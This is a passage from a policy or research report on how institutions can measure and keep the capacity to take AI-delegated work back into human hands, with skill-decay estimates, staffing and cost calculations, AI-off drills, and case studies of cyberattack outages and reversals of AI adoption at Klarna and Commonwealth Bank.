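| Park and colleagues | Forgetting rates in four fields, each from one result; learning and forgetting rates from school mathematics scores | The simulation's learning rate, the pull of a better AI system and the pressure from colleagues |
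| Huang and Vishnoi | None | All rates in the numerical examples |

Park and colleagues' four forgetting rates are less well supported than they appear. For colonoscopy, they converted a 21% relative fall in detection over 12 weeks into a loss of 2% a week. At that rate, a doctor who found adenomas in 28% of patients would find them in only about 10% after a year of full delegation. The colonoscopy studies give no sign of so steep a fall. For aviation, they treated the failure of 38% of pilots on a task as a 38% loss of skill, although a small loss could push many pilots just below a pass mark. For education, they used the mathematics students who had practised with a chatbot, but those students were learning the material for the first time, so their lower exam scores are little evidence of forgetting.

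Their analysis of mathematics scores uses more data, with 102 results from 15 countries. But it treats internet adoption as a proxy for delegation, and they acknowledge that it cannot establish causation. No one has yet estimated both the learning rate and the forgetting rate for a group of professionals working with AI.

### Estimating the rates in one institution

Singh and colleagues, and Huang and Vishnoi, describe records that an institution could use to estimate its own rates. For each person, the institution would record which cases she worked on herself, which she checked and which the AI system handled alone. It would regularly give her a random selection of cases to work on without AI, and run the system alone on comparable cases to measure the system's skill and failure rate. To estimate *k*, it would also need to record whether she formed an opinion before seeing the system's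 output, and whether she later learned the right answer.

These records have to include cases that nobody questioned at the time. If a hospital counts only the errors that radiologists notice, a department that has stopped checking carefully will appear to have an excellent AI system. An independent review of randomly chosen cases would give a more accurate failure rate.

The institution can find the share it needs without estimating *f* and *g* separately. In Singh and colleagues' equation, the change in skill rises in a straight line with the engagement share, for people who start at the same level. Suppose radiologists who read 40% of cases themselves lose three points on the unaided test in six months, while similar radiologists who read 80% gain one point. The line between them crosses zero at 70%, the estimated share that keeps skill steady. This method doesn't assume that people learn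 only from failures, because the scores reflect whatever they learned from. Testing a third group at 60% would show whether the line is straight. The hospital should assign the shares at random, since the keenest radiologists might otherwise choose more cases and study more.

Measuring small changes takes many cases. A hospital needs about 900 readings of scans with cancer in each round of testing to have an 80% chance of finding a fall in the detection rate from 85% to 80%, at the usual 5% significance level. Thirty radiologists could supply them by reading 30 such scans each, but differences between readers would raise the number needed, and so would splitting the readers into groups. A small hospital would have to pool its results with other hospitals or wait several years for a clear trend. It would also have to start again after a major software update, because a new version changes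 both how often the system fails and which cases people see.

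## Counting the people and equipment available for manual operation

A hospital can take back from AI only as many scans as its radiologists have the time, equipment and authority to handle, however well they read. This volume is the hospital's manual capacity, which it can estimate from drills with the AI turned off, a staff list and an inventory of everything else the work requires.

### From a staff list to a weekly volume

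A drill shows how many cases one person can complete in a week to the required standard. If *N* people are available, each completes *q* cases a week, and the weekly demand is *D*, the share they could cover is

*C* = *Nq* / *D*

Take the lender with 20 underwriters. At 40 minutes an application, each could decide 60 applications in a 40-hour week, so together they could decide 1,200. But the staff list overstates the number available. Suppose three underwriters are ill or on leave in a typical week, and two have moved to jobs that the lender can't leave empty. The other 15 could decide 900 applications, or 30% of the minimum service if that is 3,000 decisions a week.

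The value of *q* also depends on how long people must work manually. Moore, Khurshid and colleagues (2023), in *A resilient workforce*, held focus groups with 36 Irish health workers whose computer systems had gone down after a cyberattack. One described working more than 16 hours a day, and radiotherapy staff who normally had weekends off treated patients every weekend for weeks. Participants found the stress worse than the cumulative effect of the Covid-19 pandemic, and one said that sick leave had risen sharply. An institution that may have to run a function manually for a year should therefore base *q* on normal hours. It can report the extra output from overtime separately and state how many weeks staff could sustain it.

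Each person should also be counted only once. If the lender would borrow underwriters from its fraud team, it has to subtract the fraud checks that would stop.

### Tools, records and permission

People also need software or equipment that runs without the AI system, written procedures that match current practice, access to records, supervisors, and authority to make the decisions. The scarcest essential resource limits how much work people can do manually.

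Suppose the lender kept only ten licences for its old case-handling software, so only ten underwriters can work at once. That lowers the limit from 900 decisions a week to 600. The lender's rules also require a senior underwriter to countersign each decision, and the only one left can sign 450 a week. The lender's capacity is therefore 450, or 15% of the minimum service. Hiring ten more underwriters would not raise it. Authorising a second senior underwriter would raise it to 600, and five more licences would then raise it to 900.

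Some shortages slow the work without stopping it. An underwriter who has to telephone an employer because she can't open the payroll record may still reach a decision, but in 70 minutes instead of 40. The drill will show this delay only if staff are limited to the forms, logins and records that would remain without the system. Someone who didn't write the manual procedure can check it by following it from start to finish, and will soon find any step that relies on software the lender no longer owns.

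### When demand outgrows the workforce

An institution can keep all its staff and their skills and still become unable to do most of its work manually, because the volume of work has grown. Suppose 12 council employees answer 600 planning enquiries a week. The council introduces an AI system that answers immediately and free of charge, and residents begin to send 1,800 a week. If the council later withdraws the system, the original 12 employees can answer only a third of the enquiries, and the council would need 36 to answer them all.

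Departures and lost skill make the shortfall worse. If the original workforce could just meet the original demand, the share it can now cover is

*C* = *sr* / *G*

where *s* is the proportion of the workforce that remains, *r* is their current speed relative to their former speed, and *G* is the growth in demand. If half the staff have left, the rest work at 80% of their old speed and demand has tripled, *C* is 0.5 × 0.8 / 3, or about 13%.

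The council may not need to answer all 1,800 enquiries. Some residents ask only because asking is easy, and if the minimum service is 900 enquiries, the original staff could answer two thirds of them. But the council should check whether the extra answers have replaced other work. If builders now use the system to correct their drawings, and planning officers have stopped looking for those errors, the council can't stop providing the answers unless the officers start checking again.

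Software firms may already face this problem. According to Singh and colleagues, AI generates about three-quarters of new code at Google, up from about half in late 2025, and engineers approve it. These shares are compatible with very different levels of manual capacity. If Google's engineers still write as much code as they did in late 2025, total output has doubled, and they would have to write four times as much to maintain it without AI. They could write more if they stopped reviewing AI code, but perhaps not four times as much. If total output has stayed the same, the engineers now write half as much as before and may be able to return to their earlier volume. A firm can tell which case is closer to its own only if it records how much work it completes and how many hours its engineers spend writing and reviewing. Finished features or repaired faults would be a better measure of work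 than lines of code, since an AI system may use more lines for the same job.

### Staff available now, later and after training

A single headcount combines people who could start tomorrow with people who could start next year. The lender might separate them as follows, assuming it has already dealt with its shortage of licences and senior underwriters.

| Group | People | Decisions a week, each | Available from | Running total | Share of minimum service |
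|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwriters in post | 15 | 60 | First day | 900 | 30% |
| Former underwriters who have agreed to return | 6 | 40 | Week 5 | 1,140 | 38% |
| Trainees | 10 | 60 | Month 10 | 1,740 | 58% |

The recall list needs the most checking. Former employees retire fully, let professional registrations lapse or take jobs they won't leave, so the lender should phone them every year and count only those who agree to return. It should also test some of them, because they have had no practice. Trainees reduce capacity at first because experienced underwriters have to teach them.

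Even current staff may need training to work manually. Many of the Irish health workers had only kept records on a computer, and Moore and colleagues found that more experienced staff had to train them to work on paper. Once those experienced staff retire, a hospital could have the same headcount but nobody to explain the manual process.

A cut in junior recruitment reduces future capacity long before it reduces the number of qualified staff. Suppose a hospital group has 40 radiologists, two leave each year, and it recruits two trainees a year, who each take five years to qualify. If an AI system takes over the simpler scans and the group stops recruiting trainees, those already in training will keep the number at 40 for five years, after which it will fall by two a year. Even if managers resume recruitment as soon as a vacancy goes unfilled, the new trainees will not qualify until year ten,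 when the group will be down to about 30 radiologists. A count of manual capacity should therefore list trainees by the year in which they will qualify.

### Manual operation after three cyberattacks

The best evidence about manual capacity under real conditions comes from cyberattacks on a power grid, an aluminium producer and a health service. These attacks disrupted computing in general, so staff often lost email, telephones and records, which a hospital withdrawing its screening software would normally keep. Those losses made manual operation harder than it would be after withdrawing an AI system alone. But most of the staff had the advantage of having done the work themselves with the help of computers, whereas an institution that has delegated a function to AI may have few such people left.

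On 23 December 2015, attackers took remote control of the systems that three regional electricity companies in Ukraine used to operate their substations. They opened circuit breakers in at least 27 substations and cut power to about 225,000 customers. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the electricity industry security centre E-ISAC and the training institute SANS, explains that the attackers also locked operators out of their workstations and disabled the devices that carried commands to the substations. Operators therefore couldn't reclose the breakers from the control room. The companies switched to manual operation. Staff had to intervene by hand at the substations, according to CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*.

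Power returned to the affected customers after several hours. Two months later, CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, a US government account, described all three companies as still operating under constraints, but did not specify how large those constraints were.

The Ukrainian crews could close breakers by hand, and closing one can restore power to thousands of homes. Most functions that institutions delegate to AI would need human effort for every case if done manually, so a small crew could not restore them in an afternoon.

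Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer, lost computers across its worldwide business in March 2019. Four of its five business areas kept production close to normal, although Hydro says they relied on labour-intensive workarounds and manual procedures. The company's *Update on cyber-attack March 28* reports that energy and alumina production ran as usual, while the smelters and rolling mills needed more manual operation.

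The attack stopped the plants of the fifth area, Extruded Solutions, which makes components for carmakers and builders. The division was back to 50% of capacity by 21 March, as Insurance Journal (2019) reported, and to 60% by the following Monday. A day later, AlCircle's *Hydro’s Extruded Solutions division now runs at 70-80% capacity* reported that three of its units were producing at 70–80% of their normal rate, but the fourth, Building Systems, was almost at a standstill. Building Systems restarted that week, according to Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 27*. Five weeks after the attack, the division was producing about 85% of its normal output and still relied on workarounds, its head said in Process Engineering's *Hydro says business on course after cyber-attack* (2019).

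These are the company's own figures, and they don't isolate what people could do by hand. Technicians were restoring computers throughout, so some of the rise from 50% to 85% probably came from the restored computers. The 70–80% figure also excludes the worst-affected unit. An institution that reports its manual capacity should give a figure for each service, because high output of car parts doesn't help a customer waiting for window frames.

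### The Irish health service on paper

Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which provides the country's public health services, switched off all its computer systems on 14 May 2021 to contain a ransomware attack. Staff lost access to patient records, laboratory systems, email and networked telephones, and many went back to pen and paper. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review that the HSE's board commissioned, records that about 51% of software applications were working again after a month and 99% after four months.

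Those percentages measure the recovery of computers, and no comparable figure exists for patient care. On the day of the attack, 31 of the 54 acute hospitals announced that they were cancelling at least some services. Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General reported in *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) that updating health records on paper was slower than usual. The HSE told the auditor that many cancellations in that period were due to Covid-19, which made the effect of the attack hard to separate. To learn its manual capacity from an outage, an institution has to count the cases it completes during the outage.

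Radiotherapy provides the clearest example of a single shortage stopping work. *A National Cyberattack Affecting Radiation Therapy* (Flavin, O'Toole and colleagues, 2022) describes five public centres that had their staff and treatment machines but could not give external beam treatment on most of the machines, because the attack had made the information system that supplies each patient's plan unavailable. This interrupted treatment for 513 patients. Older machines that didn't need the network kept working. All five centres had resumed treatment by 30 May, after 11 working days, and in early June they were at about 50% of capacity.

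Missing records also meant more work for each patient. The centres didn't know who was in the middle of treatment or how many sessions each person had received. They used the national media to ask patients to telephone, and staff searched confidential waste bins for notes. Private hospitals, whose systems the attack had not affected, took urgent patients under a Covid-19 agreement that the HSE extended. But each transferred patient needed a new scan and treatment plan. The public centres also cancelled all outpatient appointments to free staff for this work. A hospital that relies on a neighbour for help should therefore allow for the extra work of each transfer and check that the neighbour doesn't depend on the same AI supplier.

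Staff also needed to know that they had legal protection for working in unfamiliar conditions. According to PwC's timeline, doctors, nurses and midwives received clinical indemnity against negligence claims on 21 May, a week after the shutdown. An institution can settle this in advance at little cost.

PwC judged that the services best able to continue were arguably those that still kept paper records. Chemotherapy continued with little disruption because electronic prescribing had not yet reached the whole country. The HSE's emergency plans covered events such as storms and pandemics and assumed that its infrastructure would keep working. PwC advises organisations to define workarounds for a total loss of IT lasting up to several weeks.

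A count of completed cases can be a misleading measure of manual capacity if fewer people than usual arrive. *When all computers shut down* describes a 2021 cyberattack on an Israeli hospital, after which staff wrote medical orders by hand and the hospital stopped all procedures that were not life-saving. Visits to its emergency room gradually fell. News reports had asked patients to go elsewhere, and ambulances took some to other hospitals. The staff might have been able to treat more people than arrived, or might have coped only because fewer came.

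Outages of AI systems have produced less evidence about capacity for manual operation. During the customer-support outages, agents lost an assistant that suggested replies, but the company still employed enough agents to answer every chat. If the assistant had been answering customers without agents and the company had cut its staff, the same outages would have tested whether enough people remained to take over.

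### The staffing baseline at British nuclear sites

British nuclear operators must already justify a count of this kind. The Office for Nuclear Regulation attaches 36 standard conditions to each site licence, the last of which requires the operator to maintain adequate financial and human resources for safe operation and to control any change to its organisation or resources that could affect safety. To show that it complies, the operator draws up a *nuclear baseline*, which lists the work that safety depends on, the posts responsible for it and the competence each post requires, with reasons why the numbers are sufficient.

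The operator then compares the people it has with the baseline and plans for any gaps. Before it cuts or reorganises staff, it has to grade the change by its importance for safety and document why the site would remain safe. If the change is significant, the regulator can examine that case. Controlling staff changes matters as much as counting staff, because manual capacity often disappears through small decisions that nobody recognises as changing the fallback, such as leaving one post empty after a retirement.

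An institution could write a similar baseline for each delegated function. The lender's might require 50 underwriters to make at least 3,000 decisions a week, plus extra underwriters to cover absences and enough licences and senior staff for them all. A manager who wanted to operate with 15 underwriters would then have to explain how the lender would decide the other 2,100 applications, or ask its board to accept a lower minimum.

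The nuclear model needs two additions before it suits functions delegated to AI. Staff in a nuclear baseline mostly use their skills in their normal jobs, but underwriters who only stand by for an AI failure may not. The list therefore needs to include a recent drill result for each person. The baseline also has to change with demand. Twelve people may be enough for a council that receives 600 enquiries a week, but the council should have to justify that number again well before enquiries reach 1,800.

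## Estimating the cost of switching back

A lender that needs 50 underwriters to decide 3,000 loan applications a week, but has only 15, can estimate the cost of filling the gap. The switching-back cost should include only the spending and losses that the lender would have avoided by keeping the AI system. For instance, if the system keeps running while new underwriters train, the trainees' salaries count but the supplier's fee doesn't, because the lender would have paid the fee anyway.

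### The components of the cost

Suppose the lender plans the change about a year ahead. It needs 35 more underwriters, who each cost €4,000 a month and take nine months to train. The AI system costs €50,000 a month. These amounts, like those in the table, are illustrative.

| Component | How to estimate it | Lender's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment and retraining | People missing × cost of finding, teaching and paying one until they meet the standard | 35 × €50,000 = €1,750,000 |
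| Running both systems side by side | Pay of the extra staff while they and the AI system decide the same applications | 35 × 2 months × €4,000 = €280,000 |
| Software and procedures | A quote for each item that staff lacked in an AI-off drill | €400,000 |
| Data and reasons for past decisions | Cost of reconstructing one decision × number of open cases | 12,000 × €10 = €120,000 |
| Contract penalties | Termination terms in the contract | Half of six months' fees = €150,000 |
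| Other functions that use the output | A quote from each function | 2 × €150,000 = €300,000 |
| Output lost during the change | Weekly shortfall × value of each decision | None, if the AI system runs until people are ready |
| **Total** | | **€3,000,000** |

The 15 current underwriters already meet the standard. If a drill had shown that they didn't, the first row would also include retraining them.

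The lender also needs the reasons behind past decisions, because borrowers appeal against refusals and ask to change their loans. If the AI system stored only a score, an underwriter has to work out a reason from the file. To estimate the cost, the lender can give underwriters 50 old files and time them. If a file takes 24 minutes and an underwriter costs €25 an hour, each file costs €10.

Functions that use the AI system's output may need changes even if people decide every application well. Suppose the fraud team and the pricing software both receive an affordability score within seconds of each application. An underwriter would make a decision the next day without producing a score. The lender would have to either have someone calculate the score or redesign both functions to work without it. The register of delegated functions can show which functions would be affected if it records who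 uses each output.

### Output lost during the change

In a sudden withdrawal, lost output can cost more than everything else. If people complete *C* decisions in a given week, the minimum service is *D* and each missing decision costs the lender *v*, then the total loss is

*L* = *v* × the sum of (*D* − *C*) over all the weeks of the change

With no warning, the lender's 15 underwriters could decide 900 applications a week for the first four weeks. From week 5, six former underwriters would raise that to 1,140. If the 35 trainees started on the first day, they would be ready after 39 weeks. By then, the lender would have missed 4 × 2,100 + 35 × 1,860 = 73,500 decisions. At €100 each, the loss would be €7.35 million, more than twice the other components combined. The loss would be larger if the AI system had been handling more than the minimum.

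Some applicants would wait. If half did, the lender would lose €3.7 million in business and spend about €0.6 million on staff time to clear the backlog. It could estimate the share who would wait from the number who gave up during earlier delays. Its budget should include the lost business, which is easy to leave out because nobody sends an invoice for it, and the cost of any extra mistakes people make in their first months.

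### One-off and running costs

The €3 million is a one-off cost. Afterwards, the lender would pay 35 extra underwriters €1.68 million a year and save €600,000 a year in AI fees, so its running costs would rise by €1.08 million a year. The total of these extra costs would exceed €3 million during the third year.

A single total would hide the difference between one-off and recurring costs. A permanent ban on AI would cost the lender €8.4 million over five years. If the lender instead expected to use AI again after a year, most of its cost would be one-off. It might then prefer to hire temporary staff at a higher salary rather than train 35 people.

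### Why the price of changing suppliers is too low

The same lender might be able to move to another AI supplier for €350,000, made up of the €150,000 penalty and €200,000 to connect and test the new system. That is less than an eighth of the cost of returning to people. The new supplier's system replaces the old one, so the lender doesn't have to hire or train anyone, and the fraud team still gets a score within seconds.

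Experience with ordinary outsourcing can also lead a firm to underestimate the cost of switching back. When a firm ends a contract with a company whose staff do the work, it may be able to take over those staff, but an AI supplier has no such staff to transfer. In 2019 the PRA reviewed how British insurers would cope if the companies that administered their policies failed. The good practices it found included contracts that allowed the supplier's employees to transfer to the insurer under employment law.

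European and British rules already require many firms to plan how they would leave a technology supplier. These plans are a useful source of cost estimates, but they were not written for returning work from AI systems to people.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to have exit strategies for technology services that support critical or important functions. *The AI Resilience Gap* notes that these services include AI systems. A firm must be able to leave a supplier without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory duties or harming the service its clients receive. It must test its exit plans, and its contracts must provide a transition period during which the supplier keeps providing the service. The firm must also plan how to transfer the service to another provider or "reincorporate" it in-house. A bank could bring the service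 in-house by running a model on its own servers, so DORA's exit rules allow a return to human performance but do not require a firm to plan or price one.

The PRA's *SS2/21*, which sets out its expectations for outsourcing, comes closer. It covers the *stressed exit*, in which a firm has to leave a supplier because of a disruption that its other continuity measures can't handle, such as the supplier's insolvency. The firm can choose how to leave, provided that its important services continue. Before signing a contract, it should estimate the cost, staffing and timing of both a stressed and an ordinary exit, and identify the skills it would need. The good practices from the 2019 review include asking whether bringing a service in-house would require more staff, where they would work and whether the infrastructure exists. An insurer that answered these questions for a return to manual work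 would have much of its estimate for switching back. But the PRA would also accept a plan to move to another AI supplier, which would need none of those staff.

The European Union's Data Act sets rules for switching away from cloud services. According to NORDIA Law's *What Does Cloud Switching Under The Data Act Require Of Providers* (2026), these rules will often cover AI sold as a cloud service, although the boundary is unsettled. A customer can move its data and digital assets to another provider or to its own computers. The notice period can't exceed two months, and the provider normally has 30 days to complete the move. From 12 January 2027, providers can't charge for switching, except for services built mainly to one customer's needs.

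None of this covers having people do the work again. The thirty-day transition is far too short to train an underwriter, but the customer may extend it once, for as long as the customer considers appropriate. A lender moving its data to its own servers might use the extension to keep the AI system running while its trainees learn. To protect trade secrets, the provider may withhold data about the internal workings of its service. The lender could then recover every application and outcome but still have to reconstruct the reasons for the decisions.

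The ban on switching charges does not make even a change of supplier free. The customer may have to pay two providers during the transition and have engineers reconnect its applications, according to Market Business News' *EU cloud switching fees end in January*. OVHcloud, a cloud company that wants to win customers from larger rivals, cites "teams trained on a single environment" as another obstacle in TechRadar's *The EU is banning cloud switching fees*. Early termination penalties also remain. A proposed amendment would expressly allow proportionate ones, according to Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*. The Council of the EU announced its position on the wider package in October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026), but The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported that talks with the European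 Parliament had not yet begun.

### Institutions that returned work to people

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its customer-service chatbot did the work of 700 human agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had put too much weight on cost and quality had suffered. Ivanova (2025) reported in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* that Klarna was recruiting so that customers could always reach a person. The new scheme then had two freelance agents, with pay starting at 400 kronor (about $41). Klarna kept the chatbot and described itself as "very much still AI-first". It already had a few thousand human agents through outsourcing companies, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. Because Klarna could call on these experienced agents, its recruitment provides little evidence of the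 cost of rebuilding a service from nothing.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision sooner. In late July 2025 it said it would cut 45 customer-service roles because a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, but it withdrew the cuts within weeks, according to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked*. The Finance Sector Union, which represented the staff, said calls were rising and the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. HCAMag's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs* reported that the bank apologised and accepted that it "should have been more thorough" in assessing the roles.

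The bank let the affected employees choose between staying in their current roles, moving to another job in the bank and leaving, according to The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*. The bank didn't have to recruit those who stayed, and they needed little or no retraining. The main costs were probably overtime, managers' time and damage to staff relations. If the bank had changed its mind two years later, it would have had to find and train replacements.

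*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) is the largest collection of public-sector cases. It lists 61 automated decision systems that authorities in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had cancelled, paused or banned. Of these, 31 were already in use. Authorities stopped another nine after a pilot and three during development, and the other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums that appeared to come before any use. Doubts about whether the system worked contributed to 31 of the 61 decisions, and legal action contributed to 19.

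Cancelling a system doesn't always return work to people. In sixteen of the cases, government agencies gave up facial recognition. A police force that does this may search fewer faces rather than ask officers to compare thousands of photographs by eye. If a cancelled system wrongly accused people of benefit fraud, the government may also owe large sums in compensation. An estimate of switching-back cost should leave out this compensation, because the government would owe it even if nobody took over the work.

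### Why known reversals look cheap

Public reversals are a poor guide to the average cost of switching back. Klarna's reversal was partial, Commonwealth Bank's came early, and nearly half of Redden and colleagues' cases ended before the system was in full use. Institutions that find switching back too expensive keep their AI systems, so lists of reversals omit these institutions.

Averaging costs only across organisations that switched back can greatly underestimate the cost of switching, because those facing higher costs are less likely to do it. Suppose ten lenders regret delegating their loan decisions to AI systems. Returning the decisions to people would cost the first lender €1 million, the second €2 million, and so on up to €10 million for the tenth. Each would gain €4.5 million, before subtracting that cost. Only the first four would switch back, at an average cost of €2.5 million.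 The average for all ten is €5.5 million, more than twice as high.

Publicity introduces a different bias. Redden and colleagues relied on experts' suggestions and public sources, and acknowledge that their list may be incomplete. Of the 31 systems that authorities cancelled after use, 17 had attracted critical or investigative media coverage. Systems that authorities dropped quietly, perhaps at little cost, are less likely to appear. The listed cases could therefore be more expensive than average, although the study doesn't compare their costs.

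An institution can reduce the first bias by also collecting estimates from organisations that considered a reversal and rejected it. Reversals forced by events such as a ban or a cyberattack also help, because they include expensive ones that nobody would have chosen.

### How the cost grows

The cost of recruitment rises as former staff leave and demand grows. If the lender had *N* underwriters when it delegated the work, a share *a* of those remaining leaves each year without replacement, and demand grows at a rate *g*, then after *t* years it must hire

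*H* = *N*(1 + *g*)ᵗ − *N*(1 − *a*)ᵗ

A lender that starts with 50 underwriters and loses a fifth of them each year will have lost 10 after the first year. At €50,000 per recruit, replacing those 10 would cost €500,000.

| Years since delegation | Underwriters left | Hiring cost with constant demand | Hiring cost with demand growing 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | €0.5 million | €0.75 million |
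| 3 | 26 | €1.2 million | €2.05 million |
| 5 | 16 | €1.7 million | €3.2 million |

With constant demand, the cost rises fastest in the early years and can't exceed €2.5 million, the cost of hiring all 50 again. If a lender first estimates the cost in year five, most of the increase has already happened. The cost per recruit may also jump when the last underwriter who could teach the work leaves.

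The cost of switching back can grow faster than the number of dependent functions. If ten functions used the affordability score instead of two, adapting them at €150,000 each would cost €1.5 million. If each of the ten also exchanged data with all the others, testing the 45 connections at €20,000 each would add €0.9 million. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues also assume that reversal costs compound as dependencies multiply, but they have not measured this growth.

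### Former staff and competing employers

Plans that rely on former staff can fail if too few of them return when needed. If only two of the lender's six former underwriters came back after a sudden withdrawal, the lender would miss another 5,600 decisions before the trainees were ready, at a cost of €560,000. Commonwealth Bank avoided this risk because it could offer to keep its employees in the jobs they already had.

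An estimate for one lender also assumes that other lenders aren't hiring. If a regulator banned AI from deciding loans, 20 lenders might each look for 35 underwriters when only 200 were available. Most lenders would have to train beginners and compete for the few people able to teach them. Pay would rise as well, and the lender would have to raise it for its existing underwriters too or lose them. A 25% rise for all 50 underwriters would add €600,000 a year, taking the extra running cost from €1.08 million to €1.68 million.

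A general ban might reduce one cost, the business each lender loses to faster competitors. When a single lender slows down, its applicants can go elsewhere, but under a ban the competitors would be slow too, so more applicants would wait. A regulator therefore can't estimate the cost of a ban by multiplying one lender's estimate by 20. It has to estimate the shortage of underwriters across the whole market and count the harm to borrowers who wait months for a decision, even where the lenders eventually keep their business.

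## Measuring how long restoration takes

Most of the lender's loss in a sudden withdrawal came from the 39 weeks it needed to train new underwriters. An institution that still has enough people can measure such a delay by withdrawing the AI system in a drill and timing the recovery. One that has lost those people has to estimate how long it would take to replace them. Two American efforts, to rebuild the air traffic control workforce and to recreate a lost material for nuclear warheads, show how such estimates go wrong.

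### Safe state, minimum service and full service

An institution that loses an AI system first has to reach a safe state, in which the interruption does no immediate damage. A chemical plant's emergency shutdown system can do this in seconds, and a lender can do it by holding applications instead of making doubtful decisions. But a plant that has shut down produces nothing, so the time to reach a safe state is a poor predictor of the time to restore minimum or full service. Some functions, such as flying an aircraft, have no safe state to wait in.

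The *restoration curve* shows the share of the required service that people deliver at each date after the AI system is withdrawn. For the lender, which requires at least 3,000 decisions a week, the curve starts at 30%, rises to 38% in week 5 when former underwriters return, and reaches 100% when the trainees qualify after 39 weeks. If the AI system had been deciding 4,000 applications a week, matching that volume would require about 67 underwriters instead of the 50 needed for the minimum, and the curve would have to reach 133%.

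If *R*(*t*) is the curve and *m* is the minimum service, restoration time is the earliest *t* after which *R* stays at or above *m*. Staff working double shifts might reach the minimum in week 2 and drop below it in week 6 from exhaustion. The institution should therefore decide beforehand how long people must maintain the minimum service, for example four weeks, and count only work that meets the quality standard.

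The whole curve contains more information than the restoration time. Two services might both take 39 weeks to restore, but one might run at 90% of its minimum during that time while the other delivers nothing.

### Running an AI-off drill

To measure restoration time, an institution withdraws the AI system from a whole working unit, not just from individuals taking a test. Suppose a breast screening site wants to know how quickly its radiologists could resume all the reading. It first lists the signs that would trigger a withdrawal, such as corrupted images, a detection rate outside set limits, or a radiologist's judgement that something is wrong. A tester then simulates one of these signs without warning and starts a clock. The tester records when somebody decides to withdraw the system and when the site reaches its minimum service, because the delay before the decision also counts against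 the site's tolerance.

Someone on duty needs the authority to withdraw the system without first reaching the supplier or head office. If the plan names a manager who is on leave, the drill should record how long it takes to find a substitute.

The radiologists on that day's roster then read the examinations at the volume of an ordinary or busy day. The drill continues at least until they have stayed at or above the minimum through a change of shift. Observers record errors, postponed examinations and every time someone consults the software. The software can keep running, hidden from the radiologists, so that the tester can catch a missed cancer before the woman receives her result. The site also sets an error limit at which it will stop the drill, and reports a stopped drill as a failure to restore the service.

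The drill should include putting the AI system back into use. After a real fault, the site would find the cause and check the data before using the software again. It could then use the software only for advice for a few weeks, while radiologists still read every image, and compare the software's results with theirs before delegating again. The tester should also count the backlog at this point. If the site kept up only by postponing 2,000 examinations, it did not deliver the minimum service.

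### Time required and time available in nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators have a method for judging whether people can act in time. The safety analysis of an American reactor may rely on operators to do something by hand, such as starting a pump when an automatic system fails. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Human Factors Engineering* (2016), a guide for its reviewers, calls for evidence from the plant that operators need less time to act than they would have.

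The plant calculates the time available from how the reactor would behave. To get the time required, it adds up the time for separate steps, such as acknowledging an alarm, choosing a procedure and checking a valve, and allows for diagnosis, communication and travel. The calculation may assume only the smallest permitted crew and the equipment that would still work during the event. If the plan needs more people, the time required includes calling them in.

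The plant then adds a margin for error. One acceptable margin is the longest time operators would need to recover from any single plausible mistake. Independent reviewers check the estimate, and then every crew performs the action in real time in a simulator. For manual actions during fires, the NRC also calls for timed demonstrations in which staff carry out the steps as far as possible.

The crews' average time must not exceed the estimate, and each crew's time plus the margin must be less than the time available. Suppose the estimate is 20 minutes, the margin is 5, and 30 minutes are available. Five crews take 14, 15, 16, 17 and 28 minutes. Their average of 18 is within the estimate, but the slowest crew's time plus the margin is 33 minutes, so the action fails the test. An institution that tested only its fastest crew would have reported 11 minutes to spare.

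A bank or hospital could use the same comparison with two changes. First, the NRC suggests automating an action when operators can't perform it in time. For a function delegated to AI, this helps only if the new automation works without the AI system, as a set of fixed rules might. Second, the NRC doesn't expect plants to repeat the full simulator test periodically, as long as they monitor whether operators keep the necessary skills. An institution whose staff only stand by for an AI system has more reason to repeat the full test.

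### Seventy-two hours without AI

Under a 2026 proposal, each chemical plant would have to prove it can run for 72 hours without AI, within agreed error limits. Plants would also measure how long staff take to gain stable manual control, perhaps against a target of 30 minutes, and what share of staff have taken part in drills. This test is more informative than a policy that promises human oversight, because a plant can fail it.

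The proposal illustrates the idea with a hypothetical exercise on a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. An AI system has adjusted the column for three years when it begins to recommend aggressive settings that make the process oscillate. Staff switch it off and expect to stabilise the column within 15 to 30 minutes. They need considerably longer because the AI dashboard has disappeared and newer operators don't know the normal manual settings. Because the exercise is hypothetical, it is not evidence of how long recovery takes, but it suggests what a real drill should time.

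Even a real 72-hour success can be misleading. If managers announce the date, they can cancel leave, clear the backlog and find the old forms beforehand. A quiet period hides a shortage of capacity, since a team that can handle only 600 cases a day will look fully restored if 500 arrive. Three days may also be too short to include a serious complication. If complications like this occur at random, once every 30 days on average, a 72-hour drill has only about a 10% chance of including one.

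Overtime can also hide a staff shortage in such a short drill. Suppose the lender had 40 underwriters and needed 600 decisions a day. If each application took 40 minutes, they could make 720 decisions in a 12-hour day and pass the drill. In a normal eight-hour day they could make only 480, 80% of the minimum.

Permanently withdrawing an AI system also creates work that a three-day drill doesn't test. The institution has to replace people who leave, teach newcomers, and maintain tools that nobody used while the system was running. During a short drill, staff can often rely on forecasts or settings that the system produced the day before, but these soon go out of date. Chemical operators might be able to hold a column steady for 72 hours but not restart it or set it up for a different product.

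A successful 72-hour drill is therefore good evidence that the lender could handle an outage of up to three days, if the drill was realistic. To learn about permanent withdrawal, the lender could run one regional office without AI for a year. That would expose problems with recruitment and training while the AI system continued to serve most customers.

### Estimating time when the people have gone

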